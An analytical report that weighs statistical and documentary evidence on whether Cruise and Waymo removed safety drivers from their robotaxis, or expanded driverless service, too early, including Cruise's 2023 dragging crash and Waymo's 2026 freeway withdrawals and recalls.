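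Conservative Bayesian inference combines test miles with other evidence, such as design reviews and simulation. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible crash rate, which no engineer can honestly supply. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) uses only a partial statement, such as 80% confidence that the rate is below some value. Many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest final confidence.

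Suppose Marlow accepts at most one serious crash per 10 million miles (p), and its engineers are 80% confident that the true rate is no higher than one per 100 million (ε). The least favourable prior puts the whole 80% exactly at ε. It puts the other 20% just above p, where clean driving is slowest to expose an unacceptable rate. After n miles without a serious crash, the odds that the rate is acceptable are at least

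prior odds × e^((p − ε)n)

The table shows the resulting confidence for three starting points. The first distance is California's legal minimum for testing with a safety driver.

| Confidence before road testing | After 50,000 clean miles | After 1 million | After 10 million | After 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.1% | 52% | 71% | 94% |
| 80% | 80.1% | 81% | 91% | 98% |
| 95% | 95.0% | 95% | 98% | 99.6% |

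A million miles without a serious crash barely change Marlow's confidence that such crashes are rare enough. Nearly all of that confidence has to come from the engineering argument, so an investigator asking whether a removal was premature in process should spend more time on the safety case than on the mileage.

A serious crash should change confidence in a system much more than crash-free miles do. Earlier versions of the method covered conventional safety-critical software with no recorded failures. Automated vehicles do crash, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a more general formula that allows for failures. If Marlow's engineers start with 80% confidence and a serious crash happens within the first million miles, their confidence should fall to 30% or less. Road testing before a removal is therefore quite good at revealing an unsafe system, but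 it provides only weak evidence that a system is safe.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini require less evidence because they estimate the risk only over the next stretch of driving. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes how they tie each stage of deployment to this estimate, so that exposure stays small while there is little evidence.

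By the rule of three, after a million miles without a serious crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on the crash rate is about three per million miles. At that rate, ten cars that each drive 1,000 miles have about a 3% chance of a serious crash among them, while a fleet that drives another million miles has about a 95% chance. The same test record could therefore justify removing safety drivers from a few cars without justifying the expansion that follows.

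Both calculations assume that the test miles resemble future driving. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a way to carry evidence from one setting to another. Its invented example sets a limit of one failure per 1,000 driving scenarios. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new setting, confidence that the system meets the limit is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence to about 90%, where it levels off because more evidence from the old setting cannot rule out that the new one is harder.

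In that example the new setting is easier, with adverse conditions in 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. Marlow could not assume the same if it moved from city streets to freeways. Removing the driver also changes the conditions, so evidence gathered with a driver applies only to the extent that Marlow can show the car copes without the driver's takeovers.

### How little three reversals show

Like the crash record, the record of reversals contains too few cases for a precise estimate. Three of the seven known operators reversed (43%), but the 95% interval for the underlying share runs from about 10% to 82%. If a fuller count found 12 programmes and still only three reversals, the share would be 25% and the interval about 5% to 57%. Reversals could be rare or the usual outcome for driverless programmes, and the data are consistent with both.

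These intervals account only for chance. They are calculated as if the programmes were a random sample of independent cases, but the records differ in length and completeness, and one company's crash can make every regulator stricter.

With so few cases, the likelihood ratio of a reversal would be uncertain even if investigators could tell premature removals from sound ones. Suppose they sorted 12 removals without error and found that companies had reversed two of four premature ones and one of eight sound ones. The estimated likelihood ratio would be 4. But if reversals had nothing to do with prematurity, chance alone would put at least two of the three reversals among the four premature removals about 24% of the time.

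## What Cruise's own documents show about its readiness

Cruise's documents provide the strongest evidence against its decision to keep driverless cars on the road after the October 2023 crash, moderate evidence against the expansion before it, and only weak evidence against the first removal of safety drivers in 2021. Two long reviews of the crash have been public since January 2024, but neither covers whether Cruise was ready for any of these steps.

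### What the two reviews left out

Cruise (2024) filed both reviews with the CPUC as one document. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told officials and reporters. It excluded "the safety or safety processes of Cruise AVs or its operations", which it thought engineers should judge. Cruise had hired Exponent's engineers to explain one crash, and they also excluded Cruise's "overall safety systems, culture, and technology".

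Quinn Emanuel's 88 interviews can establish that Cruise handled its regulators badly, and Exponent's work can explain why the car moved. Judging Cruise's decision to remove safety drivers would require its safety case as it stood in 2021, its criteria for removing them, and its list of known hazards. Koopman (2024) points out in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that the reviews do not cover Cruise's risk analysis, test strategy or backlog of unsolved hazards.

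The reports on Cruise have other gaps. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and did not have time to evaluate all the relevant software, and Cruise blacked out large parts of the published version of Exponent's report. Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel was working for GM as well as Cruise, and that its report describes none of GM's internal discussions. GM owned about 80% of Cruise and controlled its board, so any pressure from GM to deploy would bear on whether Cruise removed safety drivers prematurely. A former employee recalled a feeling inside Cruise that "GM expects us to produce" (Mathews, 2024, *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to...*).

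Koopman advises readers to assume that both reviews present Cruise as favourably as possible. If he is right, their unfavourable findings are more believable than their favourable ones.

### How the software failed

Exponent reconstructed the crash to hundredths of a second. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan cross, but it does not consider that the two might collide |
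| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 miles per hour; the robotaxi, in the next lane, is doing 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands 21.5 feet ahead of the robotaxi, the last point at which braking could have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The software sends its first braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 miles per hour, and the software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
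| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds makes the software order a stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest |

The software chose the wrong label at the moment of impact because it located a collision by looking up where its sensors had last tracked nearby objects. The woman was lying too close to the front of the car for its lidars (laser sensors) to detect more than one raised leg. The leg was bent out toward the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

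Because of that label and the map error, the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected them but never identified them as part of a person.

Exponent found that the car had registered a collision with a possible person and pulled over anyway, as Cruise had designed it to do after a side impact. The software had lost track of the woman as a pedestrian, but this did not affect its response, because after a collision it treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person.

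Exponent found no broken sensor, failed computer or software malfunction that could have contributed to the incident. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) calls this kind of problem a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system works as designed but the design does not cover the situation. Maintenance checks would not reveal such a problem, because finding it requires someone to think of the situation first.

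### What a driver or a simple rule would have changed

Koopman concludes that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. He argues that a person in the car would have prevented the dragging and might have prevented the first impact.

Koopman's claim about the first impact is weaker than his other claim. Exponent estimated that people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and that braking from the robotaxi's speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A driver who reacted as soon as the Nissan hit the woman would have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop, but had only 2.9. Koopman replies that the car should have been going slower. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. That is a fair criticism of the software, but a safety driver might well have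 let the car accelerate, since the woman was walking out of its path.

The timings support Koopman much better on the dragging. A driver who began reacting when the Nissan hit the woman would have been braking at about the time the robotaxi struck her, and would have had no reason to release the brake. Even a driver who noticed nothing until the robotaxi hit her would have responded within about 3 seconds. The car moved for 7 seconds after its brief stop, so a late reaction would still have shortened the dragging. Exponent itself concluded that an attentive human driver would have felt the impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

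Cruise could have prevented the dragging without a safety driver, though. Koopman proposes that after a collision that may involve a person, a car should stay where it is until a remote assistant has looked at the scene. Cruise's car was already pulling over when remote staff in Arizona connected by video and audio, but that happened within 5 seconds of the impact, so the wait would have been short.

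One objection is that stationary robotaxis block traffic, which San Francisco had complained about for months. Koopman suspects that these complaints led Cruise to make its cars move off so quickly, though he has no document to prove it. If he is right, Cruise created a new hazard while trying to keep its cars from blocking traffic.

Another objection is that remote staff can misjudge what they see. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team still labelled it a minor collision. Yet notes from Cruise's internal review record that one remote assistant had seen the woman thrown onto the hood and heard the bumps. Quinn Emanuel could not interview that person, so the account is unconfirmed. Even if the assistant had been slow to understand, a rule that kept the car still by default would have worked, because the car would have needed someone's approval to move.

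The rule and the safety driver differ greatly in cost, which matters for the argument that the crash was too rare to plan for. Learned Hand's formula, used in the flood experiment, gives a rough test by weighing a precaution's cost against the expected harm. Cruise paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million, according to Mathews. If the settlement roughly measures the harm, and a dangerous collision happens once every 10 million to 100 million miles, as Cruise estimated, then the fault cost between 8 cents and $1.20 per mile driven.

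If a safety driver costs $30 an hour and the car averages 12 miles per hour, the driver costs $2.50 a mile, so this fault alone would not justify keeping one on board. The rule that the car stay stopped would block a lane for a few minutes after an uncommon kind of collision, which costs far less than 8 cents a mile. The rarity argument therefore gives some support for removing the drivers, but almost none for letting the car move after it had hit what might be a person.

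Koopman would say that the calculation is too narrow, because a driver also protects against every other fault, including those nobody has listed. He thinks a driver could have prevented many of the blocked roads and the interference with emergency crews. The case for keeping drivers depends on all these hazards together, and the dragging is only one of them.

### Would reasonable testing have found the fault?

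Road testing would probably have missed it, because even at the high end of Cruise's estimate, a million miles of testing would have had only about a 10% chance of producing such a collision.

Simulation and track tests are a better standard, because engineers can choose the situation. They didn't need to test this exact crash, in which a second car threw a pedestrian over its roof, and nobody could reasonably have expected them to. Cruise told NHTSA that the fault could appear after a collision with any pedestrian low on the ground in the robotaxi's path. A person might be there after tripping, falling off a bicycle or being knocked down by the robotaxi itself.

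The car might still have passed a test with a dummy lying in the road. The software misclassified the collision because the pedestrian's leg was sticking out toward the next lane. With a dummy in another position, it might have recorded a frontal impact and kept the car stopped. Engineers would have needed many variations of the test, or some luck, to find the error.

Hazard analysis was more likely to have worked, because engineers start with the harm and look for what could lead to it. An engineer who imagined the car hitting someone and misjudging where that person was would soon have seen that moving after the crash was dangerous, even without knowing how the lidars would fail. Koopman considers it "quite foreseeable" that a crash can throw a pedestrian into another lane, and thinks a hazard analysis should have called for some response to that danger.

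He wrote this after the crash, so hindsight may have influenced him. Cruise's staff were biased too. After regulators asked on 3 October whether the car should have anticipated the Nissan's collision, Cruise employees called the question an "insane hypothetical" in messages to each other. At the meeting with NHTSA that day, someone said that the last thing a car should do with a pedestrian underneath is move. Participants later disagreed about whether the speaker was a regulator or a Cruise engineer, but nobody seems to have disputed the point.

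A document from before the crash would be better evidence than anyone's later opinion. Koopman notes that outsiders cannot tell whether Cruise had listed this risk and accepted it or had never listed it. Exponent read Cruise's justification for where its cars could pull over, but Cruise redacted Exponent's discussion of it. A reasonable hazard analysis would probably have led Cruise to keep its cars still after such collisions, even if testing had never exposed the specific error.

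### The first removal

Quinn Emanuel dates Cruise's driverless ride-hail service to September 2021. Vanian (2022) reports in *Why Cruise's self-driving cars are still in first gear* that employees were the first riders and the public followed in February 2022. The recalled software goes back to about a month after the service began, so the fault was there almost from the beginning, though perhaps not in the first driverless cars.

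Mathews spoke to 11 former employees and contract workers, who disagreed about whether the cars had been ready. One said the cars "were not ready" and that staff had said so at the time, because the company's incident database listed too many "unwanted public interactions", such as cars freezing in the middle of a four-way stop. Another thought Cruise had been getting close but went "a little bit too early". A third said the cars had been "thoroughly tested" by the time the commercial service began in 2022, citing billions of simulated miles, trials on private roads and tens of thousands of miles with human drivers. This person also said that Cruise had shrunk or stopped the fleet over even small problems after the launch.

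These accounts may partly describe different periods. The favourable one concerns a service with only a few cars. According to Mathews, staff began to clash over readiness early in 2022, after Kyle Vogt replaced Dan Ammann as chief executive, and the clashes worsened as the fleet grew in 2023. All of these people were speaking after the crash, when memories of having been worried are least reliable. A dated message would make the claim that staff objected at the time much stronger.

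The testing described by the more favourable witness also offers limited reassurance. Tens of thousands of miles without incident provide little evidence about the risk of serious crashes. The case for removing safety drivers must therefore have rested on the simulations, and no published review has assessed how realistic they were.

But a small fleet exposed the public to little of this risk. Fortune (2023) reports that Cruise began with two cars without safety drivers. If each drove 80 miles a day, they would cover about 58,000 miles in a year. Even if the fault caused a dangerous collision every 10 million miles, the chance of one in that year would be about 0.6%.

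No public document from 2021 records a hazard that Cruise knew about and ignored, or a criterion that it failed to meet. The software fault is some evidence that Cruise removed safety drivers before the risk was low enough, and the missing rule about moving after a collision suggests a gap in the safety analysis. Both are weak evidence against the decision to run a few cars without safety drivers, mainly because nobody has published the documents Cruise used to make that decision.

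### The expansion

The earliest dated warning is an anonymous letter to the CPUC from May 2022. The writer, who claimed to have worked at Cruise for years, said most staff did not think the company was "ready to launch to the public". The writer also said that Cruise's cars regularly stalled at intersections, according to Carscoops (2022), and that the company kept information about collisions from its own staff.

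All the coverage is based on one story in the Wall Street Journal, which could not verify that the letter's writer worked at Cruise, as Smart Cities Dive reported. But the CPUC confirmed that it had received the letter nearly two weeks before it allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides, according to The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems*. Soon after the paid service opened, Cruise cars bunched together and blocked a San Francisco avenue, which fits the writer's description.

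Cruise answered the letter with a staff survey. *Cruise Robotaxi Whistleblower Claims Service Is Buggy, It Launched Too Early* (Nedelea, 2022) reports that 94% of about 2,000 employees agreed that safety was a top priority. This result does not really address the letter, because employees can believe the company cares about safety and still think its cars are not ready.

The letter came months after Cruise had removed its first drivers, so it bears on the paid launch rather than the first removals. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) limited that launch to selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The letter was mostly about cars that stopped when they should have kept going, which is nearly the opposite of the fault behind the dragging. It deserves some weight as a warning that Cruise was growing too fast, but not as a prediction of the crash.

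In December 2022, Cruise applied to expand its driverless service (Cruise, 2022). By March 2023, its fleet had grown from two cars to about 160. One former employee told Mathews that Cruise was aiming for $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023, and that Vogt was making deployment decisions "on the fly at night". Vogt declined to comment. The recall in November 2023 covered 950 driverless systems.

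Cruise's internal safety assessments are more specific than the letter. The Intercept, an American news site, reported on them in November 2023. The assessments described limits in the cars' ability to recognise children and noted that there were "very few events to estimate risk from". Cruise was not meeting its goal of matching ride-hail drivers' safety around children. Its cars also had trouble detecting large holes, which Cruise had known for well over a year. One assessment estimated that a Cruise car would drive into a pit with people in it about every four years.

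Cruise disputed this account. It told The Intercept that its cars did detect children, had never hit one on the road, and had outperformed a human benchmark in tests involving children before any driverless deployment. Based on an assessment from that summer, it estimated the risk at one collision with a child per 300 million miles, and said it had since improved on that. As for the pits, it said it had made its cars better at detecting cones and kept them away from construction zones with digging.

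Cruise could not have confirmed the figure of 300 million miles from its driving record. By the rule of three, that would take about 900 million miles without hitting a child, and Cruise had driven a little over 5 million. From those miles alone, it could rule out only a rate above roughly one such collision per 1.7 million miles. The estimate must have depended on simulation or modelling, and Cruise's assessors had written that they had few events to work with.

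The unmet goal may be the most damaging evidence, but that depends on what kind of goal it was. If Cruise had made it a condition for running without drivers, every further driverless car broke the company's own rule, and the decision to deploy them was premature by its own criteria. If it was a target for later improvement, missing it in 2023 was not a breach. The published extracts don't show which it was.

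Cruise's estimate for pits shows why expanding the fleet was a separate decision. Cruise gave the estimate in years, so it applies only to a fleet of a given size. With ten times as many cars, a crash that was likely every four years would become likely about every five months. A company might accept the first rate while it works on a fix, but it could hardly accept the second.

These estimates still do not show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. If the fleet was driving 2 to 5 million miles a year, driving into one occupied pit every four years works out to 5 to 12.5 per 100 million miles. Adding the dragging fault and the collisions with children gives a total of about 6 to 23. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries over the same distance, by Kalra and Paddock's figures. The comparison favours Cruise too much, because it includes only three known hazards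 and because driving into a pit full of workers could injure several people. But the documents may seem shocking partly because nobody writes such estimates for human drivers.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, covers 1,113 reports of conflicts between Cruise cars and pedestrians. Five involved a collision and three an injury. Cruise had called the October crash its first pedestrian injury, so the other two need an explanation. The summary does not give their dates or state whether a safety driver was on board. If all three injuries happened within the 5 million miles, the injury rate was three times as high as Cruise's statement implied. In Cruise's favour, the cars took evasive action in all five collisions.

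Cruise had another warning in August 2023, a week after the CPUC approved the wider service, when one of its cars drove through a green light and collided with a fire truck that had its lights and siren on, injuring the robotaxi's passenger. The DMV had Cruise cut its fleet by half. Koopman writes that Cruise stayed within the limit but kept planning launches in Los Angeles and other cities. By then San Francisco's emergency crews had complained dozens of times about blocked roads and disrupted scenes.

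Koopman sees these incidents as ample warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too soon. They are better evidence that Cruise expanded too quickly, because most happened as the fleet grew. None pointed to the dragging fault, but a safety driver could have dealt with many of them by moving the car out of the way. Together with the internal assessments, they make a fairly good case that Cruise expanded faster than its evidence justified. The case is only moderate because Cruise said it was fixing the known problems, and no published document shows how many it had fixed.

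### The decision to keep driving

At 12:40 p.m. on 3 October, about 15 hours after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff showed the company's leaders how the car had dragged the woman. They asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Vogt and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall driving and safety records. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

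The overall record was a poor basis for this decision. A fault that causes harm once every 10 million miles or more is unlikely to show up in 5 million miles of driving, so a good average was compatible with a risk at either end of the range Cruise later estimated, or a higher one. Vogt and West were treating the risk as negligible on 3 October, before anyone had measured it. Cruise's engineers did not finish the risk assessment until 26 October.

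They also knew how much worse the crash could have been. At the same meeting, Vogt reportedly said it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet, since its programming allowed it to keep looking for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet. The car had stopped because of a mismatch in wheel speeds, not because the software recognised that a person was underneath, so it might not stop as soon in another crash like this.

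Cruise's leaders have one good argument for their decision to continue, which is that the danger over the next three weeks was probably small. Cruise drove roughly 4 million miles between February and October, so it may have driven about half a million in the period before it stopped. Over that distance, the chance of another such collision was between about 0.5% and 5%, and none happened. In terms of risk, the decision may not have been very premature.

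Strong evidence shows that it was still premature in process. The people who understood the fault asked on the day whether to pause, so the criticism does not depend on hindsight. Leaders overruled them without an estimate of the risk and closed the emergency response by that evening. Mathews reports that some staff were "livid". Koopman argues that a company should automatically stop and investigate after an injury this severe. Here, stopping would have given the engineers time to find out how likely a repeat was.

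Cruise also had alternatives to grounding its driverless cars. It had updated its whole fleet within two days of the earlier bus crash, and a temporary instruction to stay still after hitting anything other than a vehicle would have removed this particular danger. It could also have put safety drivers back in at least some of the cars, because it still had drivers supervising a test fleet on the road on 2 November, a week after the driverless cars had stopped.

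## Waymo's record and what the absence of reversals shows

Waymo first offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* lists five cities that had the service before the 2026 expansion. No known report describes Waymo putting safety drivers back in any of these services after removing them.

This claim is narrower than "Waymo has never reversed", which is false if the report about its prototypes in 2018 is right. It also leaves out the freeway testing that Waymo now does with specialists behind the wheel. A quiet change in one city would be easy to miss, so the lack of reports is only moderate evidence that there wasn't one.

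The absence of reversals does not by itself show that Waymo removed its drivers at the right time, because a company can also avoid reversals by dealing with faults in other ways or by being lucky.

### Crashes up to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes, regardless of fault, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the table follow from the percentages and differences in that comparison. The intervals come from the Poisson model and treat the human rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

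| Crashes | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Chance cannot explain why Waymo had 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. An error in the human benchmark could explain part of the gap, but only a very large one could explain all of it.

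Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the same cities. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also corrects for underreporting by assuming that 32% of crashes with any injury are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers.

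The human benchmark varies much more between cities than Waymo's own rate does. Waymo's cars have 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rate runs from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles, where the human rate is 2.49. If San Francisco's human rate were really the same as that of Los Angeles, the reduction there would still be 73%. The weighting may account for some of the difference between the two cities' human rates, since taxis work mostly on busy streets.

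Waymo's cars do least well in rear-end crashes. They had 88 that caused injuries, against 169 expected, and these make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. At intersections they had 15 injury crashes, against 404 expected. The totals do not separate the rear-end crashes in which the Waymo was the car in front, so they cannot show whether its braking surprises the drivers behind it.

### Other studies and the critics

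Insurance claims offer a different test, because they count only damage that someone thought worth claiming for. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. Against drivers of the newest cars, with modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer cars alone do not explain Waymo's advantage. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's research includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so the study is not fully independent.

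Waymo's advantage nearly disappears when researchers count every reported crash, as Chen and Shladover did in comparing its cars with Uber's. But Waymo says that in 41% of the crashes between vehicles or involving only the Waymo, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Few human drivers would report a bump like that, so the injury figures are a better guide to safety.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types. It covers every company that reports driverless crashes to NHTSA. This method cannot show whether Waymo crashes less often, but intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, which is consistent with Waymo's results for those crash types.

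There is some evidence that the software changes Bryan Reimer warns about have not distorted the overall result. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* summarises an earlier study by Kusano and colleagues, which found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles. That is close to the 82% reduction over 271 million miles. Waymo drove at least a third of the 271 million miles in the first half of 2026, so the total is less dated than it might seem. But Reimer is right that an average over years can hide a recent fault.

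Analysts cited by Quartz object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo replies that it compares them with people driving on the same types of road in the same cities. That addresses the charge of an unfair comparison, but it doesn't show how the cars would do elsewhere. The human benchmark excludes freeways, for example. The 95% reduction is therefore good evidence about Waymo's cars on city streets, but almost no evidence about the service that California shut down in November.

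### Are there enough miles for a finding on deaths?

Americans have died in crashes at a rate of about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would bring three or four deaths. That mileage is just short of the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock thought necessary to show that autonomous vehicles match human drivers. At its pace in early 2026, Waymo would have driven the remaining miles in about a week.

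Reaching that distance would not settle the question. Waymo's comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, so any of the three crashes in the table could have involved a death. If there had been no deaths, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. With one death, the limit would be about 1.7. Waymo would need about 550 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was at most half the human rate.

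The national rate is also a poor match because it includes rural roads and freeways. A proper comparison would need the death rate on the city streets where Waymo operates.

Waymo has therefore not yet driven enough miles to support a statistical finding on deaths. The drop in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely if Waymo's severe crashes are not unusually deadly. The Cruise dragging is a reason not to assume this.

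### The freeway withdrawals

Waymo's employees began taking driverless freeway rides in 2024, and the company opened California freeways to passengers in November 2025. By the following autumn, the freeway service covered the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

The first reported incidents were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures, according to the recall filing with NHTSA.

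Those measures did not prevent the next failure, which was of a different kind. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo found that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who wrote that the car "blasted through cones", swerved around trucks and sped away from the police. The passenger added that the cars "are not ready for highways".

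The committee met the next day and took the cars off freeways again. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a closure.

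Waymo reported in its filing that it first resumed freeway operations on 25 June, four days before the last driverless car received the new software. But it announced the return of rider service only on 29 July, and Barmann reported the next day that the cars would be back on Bay Area freeways "in the coming days". Waymo probably spent the roughly five weeks between those dates driving on freeways without public passengers, though it did not specify in the filing who was on board. If so, it was more cautious than the June date suggests.

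The repair still failed to keep Waymos out of closed freeway lanes. Eight more entered them between 1 October and 6 November, and three others did so on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In the spring, Waymo had restricted freeway driving the day after each cluster of incidents, but this time the California DMV acted first. In its order of 11 November, the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into places with workers and equipment, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too.

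The ban applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so it does not rule out tests with a specialist at the wheel. Before the DMV lifts the order, it wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards.

Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is hard to accept when there were eleven entries in 40 days, after a repair for the same kind of mistake. Waymo could make a better defence by showing that the rate of entries per freeway mile fell. If its cars drove many more freeway miles in the autumn than in the spring, eleven entries might be an improvement on thirteen. Outsiders can't check this because Waymo's safety page does not list freeway miles separately.

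### Was the freeway launch premature?

In Waymo's favour, it ran driverless freeway trips with employees for nearly two years before it let the public on. When it announced the November recalls, the company said that its cars may enter a closed lane in unusual circumstances, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The cars quite possibly passed thousands of closures correctly for every one they got wrong.

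But closed lanes are a normal part of freeway driving, so one would expect the hazard analysis for a freeway service to include them. Waymo's engineers could have staged the situation their cars failed to handle with only some cones, a ramp sign and a closed track, far less than Cruise's engineers would have needed to reproduce the dragging. Waymo may well have run such tests, but if it did, either the tests were too easy or the company accepted the remaining failures.

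This is moderate evidence that the November 2025 launch was premature in process. The evidence would be stronger if Waymo had published its freeway criteria, because anyone could then compare them with the test results. The recall filing also doesn't give the date the fault arose, so an update after the launch may have introduced it.

It is harder to judge whether the launch came before the risk was low enough. No one has compared how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed lanes, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn events. But a car at freeway speed among people on foot could kill someone, and the DMV thought the danger serious enough to act without waiting for an injury. A safety driver would probably have prevented most of these entries, since the cones and signs were in plain view.

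The evidence is stronger against two later decisions: bringing passengers back in the summer and keeping going in October. When passengers returned, Waymo had seen its cars fail in two ways and was relying on a repair that turned out to be inadequate. The October decision looks worse. By 6 November there had been eight new entries, yet Waymo's cars were still on California freeways on 9 November, when three more drove into a closure. Some of the eight may have come to light only afterwards, which would partly excuse Waymo, but the three near Burlingame on 5 November were already known.

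### What Waymo does instead of bringing drivers back

None of the freeway withdrawals counts as a reversal of the taxi service, because passengers kept riding in driverless cars on surface streets. But a withdrawal protects freeway road workers at least as well as a safety driver would, because it keeps the cars out of work zones there without relying on a driver to notice the cones in time.

A withdrawal is also far easier to carry out than a reversal. Waymo would have needed more than 7,700 trained drivers to staff the 3,871 recalled cars for two shifts a day. It took the cars off freeways within a day. Passengers had slower trips, but the company kept most of its business. A large operator that can restrict service this way would rarely choose a reversal, however serious the fault.

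Waymo responded to a flood in much the same way. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied car in San Antonio slowed at a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road, then drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* shows that Waymo changed its operations the same day. Waymo also temporarily suspended service in the city and limited access to faster roads where flash floods might occur, according to TTNews. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles.

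Waymo has filed at least six recalls since May 2025. The table shows what it did about each fault.

| Filed | What the recall covered | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 vehicles with software older than a November 2024 release | New software |
| December 2025 | Cars that stopped for a school bus, then set off too early | New software |
| May 2026 | Driving into standing water on faster roads | Service suspended in one city; limits on some roads |
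| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | Withdrawal from freeways, then new software |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Withdrawal from freeways; repair still pending |
| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped when police direct traffic | New software |

Half of these involved a domain restriction, and none brought safety drivers back to the passenger service. A count of reversals would therefore show no problems during the whole period.

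The number of recalls is a poor measure of danger, because a company that reported fewer faults would have a shorter list without having safer cars. Waymo files a recall even when it has already replaced the faulty software. The May 2025 filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), came six months after the release that replaced the recalled version. Waymo had also completed its update for police hand signals before it filed the related recall. That recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view.

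The school-bus recall is more worrying because school buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city, so a domain restriction could not easily solve the problem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymos that had stopped for a bus would set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo relied on new software, which it had fully deployed by 17 November 2025.

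A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fix may still have helped. The period after it was probably longer than the period before, and Waymo's fleet was growing, so the rate per mile could have fallen while the count rose. Still, some cars kept passing stopped buses when a safety driver would have known to wait.

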